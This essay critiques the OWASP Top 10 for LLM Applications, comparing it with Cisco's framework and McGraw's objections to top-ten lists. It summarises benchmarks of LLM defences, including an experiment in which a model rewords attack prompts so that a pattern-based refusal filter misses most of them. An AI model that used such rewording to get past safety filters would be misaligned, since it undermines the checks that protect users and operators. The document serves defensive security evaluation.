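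In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that existing frameworks, including OWASP's LLM and agentic lists, each cover only part of the problem. They rate the frameworks on seven dimensions and give Cisco's own a "Yes" on all seven. OWASP gets a "Yes" for AI security, a "Partial" for lifecycle scope, agents and tools, and supply chain, and a "No" for content safety, multimodal systems and unified integration.

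Cisco sells security products and chose the dimensions itself, so the perfect score is not surprising. At least one of its ratings also looks too harsh. Cisco gives OWASP a "No" for systems that handle images, audio or video, but Kiribuchi and colleagues list multimodal interactions among the concerns in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition, published after Cisco's report, covers attacks through images and audio under Prompt Injection.

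The Top 10 is narrow, as its critics say, but that is a weak objection to a document meant to raise awareness. Cisco's alternative has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. A security team could use it to plan a year of testing, but few developers would learn a taxonomy that large.

Cisco's framework also shows that a detailed taxonomy doesn't eliminate overlap. Chang and colleagues assign every technique to one objective, but caution that techniques often serve several objectives or form intermediate steps in a longer attack. OWASP has the same difficulty with EchoLeak. Unlike OWASP, though, Cisco states its sorting principle, which is that an objective is why someone attacks and a technique is how. An analyst who disagrees with a classification therefore at least knows the basis for it.

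### What happened to the web list

OWASP has said for years that its web list is meant to raise awareness, but many organisations have ignored this. Andrew van der Stock, who helped write that list, put a notice at the front of the 2007 edition asking people not to use it as a standard. In Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You’re Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020), he says the list succeeded in raising awareness but "also got adopted as the standard". He blames its approachability, saying people see ten items and assume those are all they have to deal with.

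OWASP (2013) named the payment card industry's security standard and the US Federal Trade Commission among those that refer to the list. OWASP (2017) acknowledged that a project meant "simply to raise awareness" had become the de facto standard for application security.

Buyers and auditors use the web list too. MITRE suggests that customers can use it to ask software teams to meet minimum expectations for secure code. NHS Digital's *OWASP Top 10 vulnerabilities*, guidance for organisations in England's health service, calls the list a good starting point but also tells organisations to work with their web developers "to assure compliance".

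OWASP gives its fullest warning on a page called *How to use the OWASP Top 10 as a standard*. It calls the web list the "bare minimum" for coding rules, code review and penetration testing, in which a hired expert attacks a system to find its flaws. OWASP explains that the list documents risks, and many risks are not easy to test. For example, a tester can check whether a program writes logs, but may need interviews to find out whether anyone responds to them. OWASP instead recommends its Application Security Verification Standard, a set of requirements designed for testing. It calls this standard the only acceptable choice for companies that sell security tools, and it discourages any claim of full Top 10 coverage as "simply untrue".

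The security firm NVISO agrees in *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), which calls a request for a penetration test "according to the Top 10" ill-advised, partly because the categories have become so broad. Half of them now cover more than 30 types of flaw each. Six months later, Qualys' *Is Your AppSec Program Built to Close the OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) asked readers whether their security programme could cover all ten categories. Qualys sells security scanners, so this is close to the kind of marketing that OWASP discourages.

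OWASP's own advice isn't entirely consistent. Its developer guide lists training, awareness and a starting point for testing among the uses of the web list, then tells readers to "use it in any way that promotes application security". A company could reasonably believe that writing the list into its contracts promotes application security.

### How people use the LLM list

The LLM list is following the same path. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025), a Cloud Security Alliance post, calls it a "standardized framework" and matches the Alliance's guidance to each entry. The security company CrowdStrike presents it as a shared structure that compliance and governance leaders can use to evaluate risk. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), written for Akamai, includes the company's AI firewall among the key takeaways from the new edition.

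None of these is a claim of full coverage, and there is less public evidence that buyers demand compliance with the LLM list than with the web list. But OWASP is doing less to discourage such uses. The repository page for the LLM list has no warning like the one van der Stock wrote in 2007. It offers the list to beginners as a starting point and to experienced professionals "as a reference". OWASP's September 2026 press release also quotes a supporter's statement that the project's resources "set the industry standard for secure AI".

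Researchers go further and treat the entries as a classification. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) call the list a "standardized taxonomy". They wrote ten hostile prompts for each 2025 entry and asked ten of Meta's Llama models whether each prompt was safe. The best model flagged 76 of the 100 prompts, and two models flagged none.

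This design suits some entries much better than others. One small model flagged all ten prompts about Supply Chain, which Shahin and Alsmadi describe as resilience to supply chain attacks. But a company has a supply chain vulnerability when it installs a compromised dataset or model, and recognising a suspicious sentence does nothing to detect one. Another model flagged none of the prompts about System Prompt Leakage, and they call it almost entirely vulnerable to that risk, although the test never checked whether it would reveal a system prompt. All the prompts were hostile, so a model that answered "unsafe" to everything would presumably have scored 100%.

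The ten entries made the benchmark look more complete than its method could justify. An awareness document can list a compromised dataset alongside a false answer because readers need to know about both, but giving each of them ten prompts and a percentage score in a benchmark makes sense only if the same test can measure both.

OWASP's project leads also use the entries as categories. Lambros and Wilson call their 20 candidates a "taxonomy" throughout, and they describe the deepfake that fits three candidates as a case of real ambiguity in it. A quarter of the 2026 ranking formula depends on counts of incidents by entry, which require sorting the incidents first, so the entries now have to work as a classification, at least roughly. That makes the awareness defence weaker for the 2026 edition than for the two before it.

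### A test of defences, entry by entry

A small experiment shows what can go wrong when a company reports its security by entry. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four imitation LLM applications and attacked each with the same 17 scripted probes, which covered five of the 2025 entries. The applications were simple programs with no model inside. They differed only in their defences:

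- One had no defences.
- One had a refusal filter, which rejects requests that match any of eight patterns typical of known attacks.
- One had budget controls: a cap on the length of answers, a limit of five requests a second, and a rule allowing only one model.
- One had the filter and the budget controls, as well as a login for the list of tools and a filter to remove passwords and personal data.

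The table gives the number of findings, meaning responses that showed vulnerable behaviour. One probe can produce several findings because the scanner sends it to several addresses in the application.

| Entry | Probes | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
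| LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Maiorano had expected the budget controls to stop only Unbounded Consumption, but they also removed every disclosure finding. The disclosure probes need several requests in a row, and the rate limit interrupted them before anything leaked. The application could still leak, and if its owner later raised the limit for heavy users, the disclosure problem would come back even though nobody had changed a control meant to prevent disclosure.

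In the abstract, Maiorano credits the budget controls with stopping disclosure and unbounded consumption, but the results table also has zeros for prompt injection and system prompt leakage. Maiorano explains the extra zeros later in the paper. All the probes came from one address, so once a burst of requests had used up the allowance, the application rejected whatever came next, including single prompts that would otherwise have worked. The published counts therefore make a simple rate limit look more effective against prompt injection than it is.

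In a second test, Maiorano had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reword 60 attack prompts in five ways each, keeping the intent but avoiding the original trigger words. The refusal filter had blocked four of the 20 original prompt injections (20%), but it blocked five of the 100 reworded versions (5%). For system prompt leakage, it had blocked two of the eight original prompts (25%) and blocked none of the 40 reworded versions.

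The filter stopped all six injection probes in the first test but missed four-fifths of the injection prompts in this larger set, even before they were reworded. Maiorano also writes that budget controls resist rewording, but when requests arrived slowly enough to stay under the rate limit, these controls blocked none of the prompts, original or reworded, so rewording had no protection to weaken.

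The experiment is too small for its percentages to be strong evidence about real products. For some entries, the defences of three of the four applications faced only two or three probes, and the 25-point fall starts from two blocked prompts. Maiorano added a fifth application with a real model, but put it behind the same refusal filter and got the same block rates. The experiment does show that a result of "no findings under LLM02:2025" can depend on how fast the tester sent the requests.

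Maiorano left out the other five entries because imitation chat applications can't test them. Supply Chain problems lie in the components a company installs, poisoning happens in training data, and Improper Output Handling depends on the software that receives the model's output. OWASP makes the same argument about its web list, and it is a good reason to distrust any single tool that claims to cover all ten LLM entries.

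### An older argument about top-ten lists

Much of this dispute is older than LLMs. In 2009, after the release of a list of the 25 most dangerous programming errors, Gary McGraw's *Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don't Work* argued against such lists in general. McGraw granted that they get software people thinking about attackers, and that almost any attention to security was welcome. This is essentially the awareness defence, and the eleven objections concern what happens after a list has raised awareness.

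Some criticisms of top-ten lists fit the LLM list badly. McGraw complained that such lists concentrate on coding bugs and neglect design flaws, which he thought were about half of the problem. The LLM list covers design extensively, especially under Excessive Agency and in its 2026 advice to build systems that can survive the model being fooled. McGraw also wrote that executives don't care about technical bugs, which is a reason to include categories like Misinformation.

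Other objections apply to the LLM list almost unchanged. McGraw argued that lists of mistakes help auditors more than developers, who learn better by being shown how to build things properly. He expected changes in technology to make the lists obsolete quickly, as happened to Insecure Plugin Design within two years. He also warned that metrics built on top-ten lists mislead, because the most important problems differ between organisations. For example, a company whose chatbot has no tools gains little from a good score on Excessive Agency.

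The strongest objection to the awareness defence is that top-ten lists "mix levels". McGraw's example was a list that put buffer overflows, a specific coding error, beside the failure to protect network traffic. He preferred a simple taxonomy, the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms. Its seven top-level categories show that a list can be short enough to remember and still have a sorting principle.

OWASP could answer that researchers understood ordinary software flaws far better in 2009 than LLM applications in 2023. This is a good excuse for the first edition, but it gets weaker with each new edition.

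### Which objections the defence answers

The list's purpose of raising awareness is a good answer to the complaint that prompt injection contributes to so many entries. A newcomer benefits from seeing prompt injection in several settings, because each calls for a different safeguard. Attacks that involve several entries in sequence are also not a problem for someone learning how attacks unfold.

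OWASP meant the list for teaching, but whether that justifies its mixture of flaws, attacks and harms depends on the reader. A manager can learn from the title Sensitive Information Disclosure that chatbots leak data, but a developer who receives the same title as a test result still has to find out what to repair.

The defence doesn't explain why the same entry number refers to different risks in different editions. A teaching document has to keep up with technology, and dropping the plugin entry made sense. But OWASP could give each entry a permanent identifier and print its rank separately without making the list harder to learn.

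The list's aim of raising awareness also doesn't excuse remedies that don't match the threat. Harang complains that OWASP recommended homomorphic encryption against leaks it can't prevent. That mistake is more serious in an awareness document than in a specialist catalogue, because beginners are least able to notice it.

Ranking is the hardest part of the list to defend on these grounds, because OWASP says the list is partly for setting priorities. A sensible order for beginners would put the risks that most of them will face at the top, and the first edition came close to this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, the team considered how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant to the way people use LLMs. Prompt Injection came first because developers face it whatever model they choose, and Insecure Plugin Design came lower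 because it affects only applications with plugins.

That reasoning justifies an order for studying the risks, but OWASP calls them the "most critical" risks, which most readers will take to mean the most dangerous. Beginners can't easily check that claim, so they depend on OWASP to have evidence for it. Printing the 2026 entries in three groups, which Lambros and Wilson's analysis supports, would teach beginners just as much without suggesting that the seventh risk is known to be worse than the tenth.
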